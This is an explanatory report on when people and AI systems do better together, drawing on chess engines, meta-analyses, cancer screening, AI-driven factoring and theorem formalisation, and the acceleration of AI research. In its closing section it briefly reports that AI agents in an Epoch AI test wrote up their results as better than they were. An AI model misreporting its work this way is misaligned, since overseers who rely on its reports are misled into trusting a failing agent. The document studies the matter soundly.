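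The 34th final began in December 2024 with only 15 players, because Tani could not find 17 who had qualified and wanted to play. Twenty months later, Tani wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) that 54 per cent of its games (about 57 of 105) had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

### Whether chess skill still helps

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared results from conventional tournaments, tournaments for people with engines, and tournaments for engines alone. According to Ciancarini and Pareschi's summary, ordinary chess skill is a weaker predictor of a player's results once strong engines are involved, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines begins to matter instead. The amateurs who won in 2005 fit this pattern.

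Ratings may be weaker predictors partly because engines leave less for any skill to affect. If nearly every game is a draw, nothing about a player, including their rating, can predict much. But skill with engines does predict results, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Tuning an engine is less clearly a contribution to playing the game, because the engine can then play without the person who tuned it. How much credit that person gets depends on whether the comparison starts before or after the tuning, as with the engineer who sets up an overnight agent and goes home.

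Ciancarini and Pareschi call the point at which a person stops adding anything a "dynamic complementarity boundary", because it moves as engines improve. On this view, chess has several automation points. Engines first did better alone at calculating tactics, then apparently at judging positions, while people still helped with openings, very long plans and the choice of engine. A person who still overrides the engine's moves has many more chances to spoil them than to improve them. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, for example, one player points to a qualifying game in which somebody with an engine and days to think made a losing capture. Even a weak engine rejects that capture immediately, so whoever played it presumably ignored the engine or made a slip.

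Ciancarini and Pareschi found 84 relevant studies of chess published between 2023 and 2026, but only seven assessed what people and engines achieve together. None tested a person with a large language model. Probably fewer than seven tested for complementarity, because the category also includes studies that compared people with and without help but not with the engine alone.

A computer can also help a player who isn't using it at the time. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a neural-network chess program, that were missing from human games, and used example positions to teach them to four elite grandmasters. All four then did better. This is a form of augmentation that changes the person. Comparing the players with the computer alone would make no sense, because the outcome is how much each person has learned.

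### Two explanations for the draws

The obvious explanation for all these draws is that people no longer contribute anything. Every player in a final has an excellent engine, and if they all play the moves it recommends, the games are effectively between engines. Recent decisive results mostly fit this explanation, since they came from a clerical error, a withdrawal and a death.

Another possibility is that chess is a draw when both sides play well. Then even a person who improved on the engine's moves would rarely win, because the opponent would still play well enough to draw. Nobody has proved that perfect play leads to a draw, but *With perfect play, chess is a draw* (2026), by a strong correspondence player, argues that grandmaster practice and engine analysis strongly suggest it. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, believed this in the nineteenth century, even though 75 per cent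 of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, according to The Spectator. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, the figure was below 25 per cent. It fell because players made fewer mistakes, not because they contributed less.

When most games are drawn, a team can understand chess far better than its opponents and still get almost the same results. Nickel (2025) says in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments end in draws. A team that won all the rest would score 51 per cent, which corresponds to a rating advantage of only 7 points.

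The draws occur even when no people are involved. At the 2023 world championship for chess programs, 21 of the 24 games were drawn, according to the results in ICGA's *WCCC 2023 Valencia* (2023). Draws also occur when players can't rely on memorised openings. In ICCF's *9th Chess 960 World Cup Final*, the computer placed the pieces in a random starting arrangement for each pairing, and all eight players finished level without a win.

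Fewer games are drawn when they start from unequal positions. The Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest for engines alone, uses openings that give one side a large advantage, and each engine plays both sides of an opening. If the favoured side wins both games, the opening decided them, but an engine that wins one and draws the other has outplayed its opponent. According to *Season 28 league 1 statistics* (2025), 36 per cent of the games in one of its leagues had a winner and the rest were draws.

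There is a hint of the same effect for people with engines. Nigel Robson, a correspondence grandmaster, took part in a trial where Black could not castle kingside but a draw counted as a win for Black. He wrote in a 2022 discussion (jefk, in *The 100 pct draw problem in ICCF (top) correspondence chess*) that the stronger players seemed likely to get better results, but that it was early days and he had played only a few games.

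Engines alone also draw most of their games from ordinary openings, so the ceiling better explains why games end in draws, although both explanations could be true. But the ceiling doesn't show that people still contribute something that the draws hide. The evidence that they do in recent years is mainly Osipov's one win, a long manoeuvre that earned nothing extra, and Robson's impression of a trial.

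### How to tell them apart

A match between an expert using an engine and the same engine running untouched would show whether the expert improves its play. Both sides would need identical hardware, the same total computing time and the same opening books, and the untouched engine's operator would enter only its first choice of move. The computing time needs to match because an expert who repeatedly has the engine analyse new ideas may use far more of it, and the extra calculation could account for any improvement.

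The games would have to start from unbalanced openings, with each side playing both colours. If the person contributes nothing, each side should score half the points. If the person does contribute but the ceiling has hidden it, the pair should score more than half. A score below half for the pair would show that chess has passed its automation point, at least with those experts.

Detecting a small advantage would take many games. If 64 per cent were draws, as in the engine league, a pair with a true scoring rate of 55 per cent would need about 144 games to stand out clearly from chance, which is close to the number in a championship final. A pair with a true rate of 52 per cent would need about 900. Adding novices as a third group would show whether any advantage came from chess knowledge or just from having a person direct the search.

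A commenter in the Lichess discussion proposed a simpler test, in which an engine enters correspondence events with three minutes a move and no human help. The commenter expected the engine to draw every game but didn't know anyone who "could be bothered" to try. The test would be worth running because losses would show that the opponents had something useful to add. A long run of draws would be much less informative, since everybody else draws too.

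Organisers have begun to change the scoring and the openings. Nickel announced a 78-game tournament, starting in November 2025, in which a player who is ahead in material at the end of a drawn game can get three points to the opponent's one. In another event, players start from unbalanced openings like those used in engine contests. One entrant, quoted in Jouni's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025), was glad to be playing where "99% of the games will not be draws". Both events could separate good teams from better ones, but every entrant is a person with an engine, so the results can't show what the people add.

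Unbalanced openings also have a drawback as a test of people. Morrow thought opening play was the most important part of correspondence chess, and he searched opponents' past games for openings that nobody had tested properly against them. If the organiser picks the openings, the person can't contribute in this way, so the test would measure only what a person adds afterwards.

### What chess leaves out

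Many of the ways a person can help a computer in open-ended work are missing from chess, so a finding that people add nothing in chess would be weak evidence about those contributions. The rules fix what counts as winning, so a player cannot propose a more useful goal, as an engineer might after realising that somebody will have to clean a pump. All the information is also on the board, so a player cannot supply facts the computer lacks, as an engineer can by remembering that a certain seal failed in salt water.

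Chess also provides immediate, undisputed results, so an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from who won. An AI system that designs pumps can run simulations, but if a simulation leaves out corrosion, the omission may take years of use to discover. In work like this, computers may take longer to reach the point where a human partner adds nothing.

The ceiling in chess may not apply to other work either. A better engine doesn't help a chess player win more often once opponents have bought it too, whereas a better pump moves more water even if every rival firm has one. A pump's efficiency may have a physical limit, but people can keep finding new uses for pumps.

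A person can check the computer's work more easily in correspondence chess than in most work with AI. The player has an average of five days to check each move and needs to choose only one. An engineer may arrive in the morning to find hundreds of files that an AI agent produced overnight, all needing a decision by midday.

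## What people and current AI systems achieve together

To find out whether people and an AI system do better together, researchers have to measure how people do alone, how the AI does alone, and how the two do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that had made all three measurements. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (no complementarity).

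Those experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most tested simple programs that sort cases into categories, not the large language models people use today.

### Which partner was stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed their 370 results as an effect size called Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The human-AI pairs averaged 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below whichever partner did better alone (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

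That shortfall of 0.23 combines gains and losses. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the pairs beat both by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the pairs fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. Their AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each. The last column of the table shows how often at least one partner would be right if their errors were independent.

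| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

When identifying birds or reading reviews, someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI could have scored about 14 or 15 points higher than the better of the two. With the AI's help, people identifying birds scored nine points higher than the better of the two, while people reading reviews scored four points lower than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they covered.

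The overall shortfall is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the analysis compares each pair with whichever partner scored higher in that experiment, and the higher of two scores is partly luck. Suppose a person, an AI and the pair would all score 70 in the long run, but each measured score is typically off by three points. The higher of the two separate scores will average 71.7, so the pair will appear to lose 1.7 points on average. This bias can't explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was clearly stronger, and it makes the gains where people were stronger more impressive.

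The choice of tasks probably worked against the pairs too. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, so they left out work that needs both. About 85 per cent of the results came from choosing among fixed options. Only 34 results came from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, and in those the pairs did 0.19 better than the better partner alone. That gain could easily be due to chance, but designing a pump is more like these tasks than like sorting reviews.

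### The same question for generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI and had AI agents do nearly all the work. The agents screened 15,495 records and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, while the three authors checked 30 papers at each stage. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35.

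Only 171 results contribute to the second figure, because fewer than one in ten included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show augmentation but not complementarity. The agents also accepted only peer-reviewed papers. Since peer review takes time, many of the models in those papers are probably well behind the best ones available now.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. The 2024 analysis had included only three experiments with a planned division of labour, too few to tell whether it helped. The newer result supports Licklider's idea of giving each partner the work that suits it, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

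*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an example of this shortfall in medicine. In an experiment on diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, only slightly above the 74 per cent for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The paper also cites a study of radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, an error similar to the double-counting that Amin and colleagues modelled.

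### Finding the questions where people are right

How much a person could add depends on how often they are right when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. The questions covered specialist knowledge, factual searches, long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and more than 420 people recruited online together provided three to five answers per question.

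Xu and colleagues used some of the questions to tune their methods and excluded one test that was too easy for the model. On the remaining 952 questions, the people's most common answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time and the model's answer was right 68.9 per cent of the time. They then combined the two with a rule that used the model's answer unless its confidence was low, in which case it used the people's. The best version of this rule was right 69.3 per cent of the time. That is about four more right answers than the model gave alone, and Xu and colleagues say their study was much too small to detect such a gain reliably.

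A perfect rule would have scored nearly 78 per cent, because people were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions. The actual rule couldn't identify those questions because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception tests, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the model was least sure about. In one version, people saw the model's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent, but the difference is less than one right answer across 122 questions. People improved by 17 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, which could be chance. They seem mostly to have adopted the model's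 good suggestions, and someone who only does that can't do better than the model.

In another version, the model split each question into about nine parts and asked people to answer the ones it was unsure of, about a fifth of them. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, although both figures come from small numbers of questions. Accuracy didn't change on the deception tests, where the weaker part of the process was how the model divided the work. When it was given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening, so nobody was asked about the AI's behaviour.

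The people in this study were not experts, so it provides little evidence about what a specialist would add. They also never discussed a question with the model. People in Riedl and Weidmann's chat experiment did, and they sometimes reached answers that neither they nor the model would have reached alone.

### Adding the best human to the best model

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used better-qualified people and a question whose answer nobody could look up. The question was which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, would raise the most money. All the forecasts were made over three days in the autumn of 2025, before the fundraising closed. Everybody worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

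The language models compared every project with every other, in both orders. The same comparisons were split among 346 managers, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final ranking. A perfect match would score 1, and random guessing would average 0.

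| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers as a group | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini and the best investor, merged | 0.67 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, merged | 0.77 |

Merging the best human's ranking with that of Gemini, the best model, produced a score of about 0.67, lower than Gemini's 0.74 alone. A rough calculation suggests that the two rankings were too similar for the human's, which scored 0.45, to improve the result. The experts' rankings had correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 with those of the top models. With equal weights, a correlation of 0.58 would give a merged score of about 0.67, matching the actual result, while a correlation of 0.2 would give about 0.77, which is higher than Gemini's score.

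An investor can be much less accurate than the model and still improve the forecast if the investor has different information. With an overlap of 0.58, giving the investor less weight would hardly have helped, because even the best weighting would have scored about 0.74.

The tournament made it hard for people to know anything the AI didn't. They couldn't try a prototype, phone a founder or add to the summaries, which another AI model had written. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards, so the investor couldn't question or respond to Gemini's reasons. Csaszar and colleagues accept that working together during the forecast might have produced gains. The sample of thirty projects is also too small to reliably distinguish 0.77 from 0.74.

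### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Laboratory tests can compare people and AI on the same questions at little risk to anyone, but cancer screening carries more risk. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

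In a trial of cancer screening in women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, with no increase in false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence of augmentation. The two groups of women should have differed only by chance, and the comparison was demanding because two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. Interim results had also shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

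The trial can't show complementarity, because no group of women was screened by the AI alone. The published results are consistent with the AI alone detecting 75 per cent of cancers, in which case the radiologists added something, or 85 per cent, in which case they overruled it too often.

The AI's rate of false alarms would matter as well. A program that flagged every mammogram would detect every cancer and be useless.

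Researchers could get an approximate answer without leaving any woman's screening to a computer. They could run the AI on stored mammograms from the women whose radiologists had no AI, then count how many of the known cancers it flagged. This would slightly underrate the AI, because if it flagged a slow-growing cancer that both radiologists had missed and that had still caused no symptoms, the researchers would count a correct warning as a false alarm.

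Augmentation may be more useful to measure than complementarity for a health service that won't let a computer read mammograms alone. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about any work where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) adds that complementarity takes no account of the resources used, and that a tiny gain in accuracy may not be worth a lot of extra checking. The Swedish radiologists, however, found more cancers with less reading.

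The result still depends on the AI being right most of the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80 per cent when the suggestions were right, but fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when they were wrong. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but wrong suggestions still made them less accurate.

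### Factoring RSA-896 on idle machines

In all these studies, people and AI worked on the same questions. A person can also give an AI agent a goal and a lot of hardware, then leave most of the work to it.

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. RSA-896 is a public challenge number with 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored it with Claude on 19 September. According to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the public record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until that month, when Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with another AI agent.

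Weis set the goal and had access to Anthropic's machines, though little is public about how closely he directed the work. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the amount of calculation one GPU would do in 30 years. A Japanese summary of Weis's announcement by technews (2026), *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, adds that Claude also managed the calculation, on up to 2,048 GPUs. The calculation used these GPUs only when Anthropic's regular work left them idle. Thirty GPU-years in ten days works out to an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once.

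The advance came from making an existing factoring method run on existing hardware; neither Weis nor Claude found a faster method. Adapting software to new chips takes skill and might once have taken a specialist a long time, but here an agent did it. The case supports Vinge's emphasis on hardware, though somebody or something has to write software that can use that hardware.

The standard formula for this method's running time gives a rough idea of what more hardware could achieve. An 896-bit number needs nearly seven times as much calculation as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number, the length of some old encryption keys, would need about 30 times as much as the 896-bit one, or around 900 GPU-years. The same 2,048 GPUs could do that in about five months if they did nothing else. But a 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for keys today, would need more than a billion times as much calculation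 as a 1,024-bit one. Faster machines alone would make practically no difference there, as in Ashby's example of the search through 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

### Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out because they seem obvious. Mathematicians expected that formalising a proof of the theorem would take years, and a group led from Imperial College London had been working on it since 2024.

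Anthropic completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for such proofs, and the final proof used about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and runs a group at Columbia University, was the researcher behind the attempt. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the run. During the run, people wrote no mathematics except a one-line statement of the theorem. They offered encouragement and occasional advice about priorities, such as Peng's instruction to "push" one major theorem "to be done soon".

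The agents also did most of the supervising. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, an agent approved a false statement because it had reasoned through a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had spent time on a proof.

Peng's most important contribution was helping to build the agents' platform before the run. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful one used Prove2Me, which Peng built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia. Prove2Me maps which statements depend on which others, so an agent can see what still needs proving. It also describes each statement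 in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

The failed attempts suggest that dozens of capable agents achieved much less without a good way of organising the work, and people had designed the method that succeeded. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the software that ran the agents also changed. Still, the platform was probably essential, even though people contributed very little once the run had started.

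Anthropic has not said what hardware the agents used, but it reports that a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 produced about six billion output tokens (words or pieces of words), or more than 6,000 a second for 11 days. Work of this kind doesn't always need a data centre. In a much smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used Prove2Me with three ordinary paid Claude accounts to formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days.

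The agents also followed a published version of Wiles's argument and built on Mathlib, a library of formal proofs that mathematicians had spent years writing. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what formalisation can now do.

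In both projects, people could check the result with almost no effort, which the engineer with a pump design cannot do. Anyone can multiply Weis's two factors on a laptop and compare the product with RSA-896. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines of Lean, which would take 150 days at one line a second, because Lean checked the proof and two independent programs confirmed it. A person only needs to check that the theorem at the top is the right one.

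### More code than software

Programmers can use automatic tests to check whether a program crashes, but not whether anybody wants it. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, while software releases rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

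Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. An increase of 180 per cent means 2.8 times as much coding. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work of releasing a program, and AI made only that part 2.8 times faster, releases would rise by 30 per cent. The 36 per cent is a guess chosen to fit the two totals. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with customers. AI may also write longer code to do the same thing, or programmers may be putting more into each release.

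The gap between releases and downloads is harder to close with better programming tools, because faster coding doesn't give users more time to try new programs.

Programmers' impressions of how much AI helps them are less reliable than measurements of their output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers used early-2025 AI tools on projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how such developers would perform today. Their mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

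The person's knowledge still seems to matter. Anthropic analyzed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that their success depended on how well they understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. An engineer who knows pumps may get a better pump program from an agent than a programmer who doesn't. Anthropic sells the agent, and its data can't rule out that people with more knowledge also choose more suitable tasks. But the finding fits the pattern that people help most when they know something the AI doesn't.

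### Agents working without a partner

*Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents without any human partner on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, and two other leading models on about 21 per cent.

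The index measures how well the AI does alone, which many studies of pairs leave out, but not how well a freelancer would do with one of these agents. On most of the projects, the professional's work was still better than the best agent's. In Vaccaro and colleagues' older experiments, pairs did better than either partner alone when the human outperformed the AI.

A freelancer could also use an agent to save time, by letting it try each project first and redoing whatever isn't good enough. Suppose a project takes ten hours to do by hand and one hour to check, and a failed attempt is useless. If the agent succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, the freelancer spends an average of 10.75 hours per project, which is longer than working alone. If it succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time, the average falls to 6.9 hours, but at that success rate working alone would be faster if checking took more than about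 four hours.

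## Effects on the pace of progress and on human control

Some people use their computers to design better computer chips or AI models, which give the next designers more help. Progress might speed up as a result, and people might find it harder to decide its direction.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try things out in their heads. Computers would run such trials much faster, and more intelligent entities could use computers to create their successors "on a still-shorter time scale". He also described how this could fail. If nobody managed to automate the design work needed for better hardware, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and people would have very powerful machines that they could not improve further.

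The economist Robin Hanson replied in 1998 that engineers had already been getting this kind of help for decades. Computers had made them effectively smarter, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not sped up because the design tasks had also become harder. Hanson thought this was normal, since people tend to make the easiest improvements first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) later measured the effect and found that keeping up the same rate of doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

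Vinge and Hanson disagree about which grows faster, chip designers' productivity or the difficulty of their work. Suppose a generation of chips takes two years to design and makes designers twice as productive. The table shows how long each generation takes to design if the work grows by a constant factor with each generation.

| Work for each generation, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
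|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Twice as much | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 3 times as much | 2 years | 3 years | 4.5 years | 6.8 years |

If the top row continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into eight years. That can't happen, so some other limit would have to slow the pace. Moore's law looks like the middle row, but chip companies also planned around it, which may have kept the pace regular. The doubling might have slowed down without the computers, so Hanson's example doesn't show that they made no difference.

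In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chip maker Intel. Its engineers design new chips on computers that get faster with each generation, so they can run better simulations and leave more of the work to software. Naam counts Intel's people and computers together as a self-improving superintelligence, yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger. Intel's growth also depends on demand for its chips, so the slowdown is weak evidence about its ability to design them. Vinding adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of other resources, such as hardware and energy.

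The philosopher Max More, who also replied to Vinge in 1998, thought superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of people and machines. He expected a surge rather than a singularity, because even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments, find money and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

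More's limits are easy to add to the top row of the table. If each generation also needs six months in a factory, the industry can never bring out more than two generations a year, however short design time becomes. Even at that rate, performance would grow about a millionfold in a decade if each generation doubled it.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

Improving an AI model's software doesn't require a new factory, so each round of improvement can be much quicker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) explains that agents at AI companies now write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Such a research team is a large joint entity working to improve its own computer part.

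METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied one such company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

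The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become to double the pace of progress. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose compute originally supplied 40 of every 100 points of progress and methods supplied 60. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies 40 points, so methods have to supply 160 for the total to reach 200, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

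Researchers also need compute to test their methods. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so making labour four times as productive only doubles the rate of discovery. Making discoveries two to three times as fast therefore requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the required multiple to ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

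So doubling the pace may require a tenfold gain in productivity, partly because of Hanson's point about harder tasks. By Cotra's reasoning, the help from AI has to keep growing even to maintain the faster pace. If it grows quickly enough, progress will accelerate further. Cotra says a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but it rests on about a year of faster progress at one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

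Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same compute, researchers would have to become about six times as productive to make software progress 2.7 times as fast. With three times the compute, about 2.4 times as productive would be enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity. It's also debatable whether to credit AI for compute that the company bought because AI had made it more useful. Credit is hard to divide for the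 same reason between Lewontin's two men when one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

Google DeepMind's results look more like Hanson's account of Moore's law. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. The lab's index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't show how much of the work people did, because a change that needed one short comment counts the same as one that took somebody all day.

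A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief in the title, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here means that AI helps people build its successors. Both statements could be true if the work is getting harder and AI is keeping progress from slowing.

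*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents could invent a training method without human guidance. The agents had to match a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. It came from a recent paper they had never seen. They could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The best of these agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

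This was only one method, and the agents might have done better on another. But the result helps explain how AI can greatly speed up a research team without replacing it. Agents can carry out a researcher's idea much faster, but the team still depends on people for many of its best ideas.

There is less evidence for the version in which joint entities design better hardware. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) says OpenAI reported that AI had improved chip designs by up to about 14 per cent on measures of power, performance and area. At a rate of one doubling every two years, a 14 per cent gain equals four or five months of progress. Companies can also turn better AI into more hardware by selling the AI and buying chips with the revenue. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter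 of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But Anthropic can't sustain this growth without enough customers, chip factories and electricity.

More's limits are already visible outside AI research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for checking AI's output. A laboratory that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from producing ideas faster.

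### Goals from the person, processing from the computer

Even if computers do more and more of the work, people might still control it by deciding what it is for. Vinge's notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), paraphrase the writer David Brin's picture of a very close union between people and computers. The computer would be a "neo-neocortex", an extra layer on top of the part of the brain that handles reasoning, and engineers could keep adding processing power to it. The human part would still supply the desires and goals.

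The engineer controls the pump's design by setting a goal only if the engineer can also tell whether the computer has achieved it. Suppose one design in a thousand scores higher than any sound design because of a flaw in the simulation. If the program tries 100 designs, there is about a 10 per cent chance that one of these bad designs will get the top score. If it tries 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent, and if it tries 10,000, it is almost certain. With the same goal, a faster computer that tries more designs is therefore much more likely to recommend a pump that doesn't work, so the engineer has to choose and check the scoring criteria more carefully as the hardware improves.

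In Epoch AI's test, the agents' own write-ups overstated what they had achieved. An engineer who read only such write-ups each morning might keep giving more work to a failing agent.

People can sometimes steer work they don't understand if there is another way to check it. Anyone could check the factoring of RSA-896 by multiplying the two factors, without following how they were found. A patient who can't judge an operation can still choose a surgeon by what happened to earlier patients. But a track record is useful only if failures show up fairly soon and the same kind of decision comes up often. It won't help the engineer much in judging a new type of seal that may corrode after ten years.

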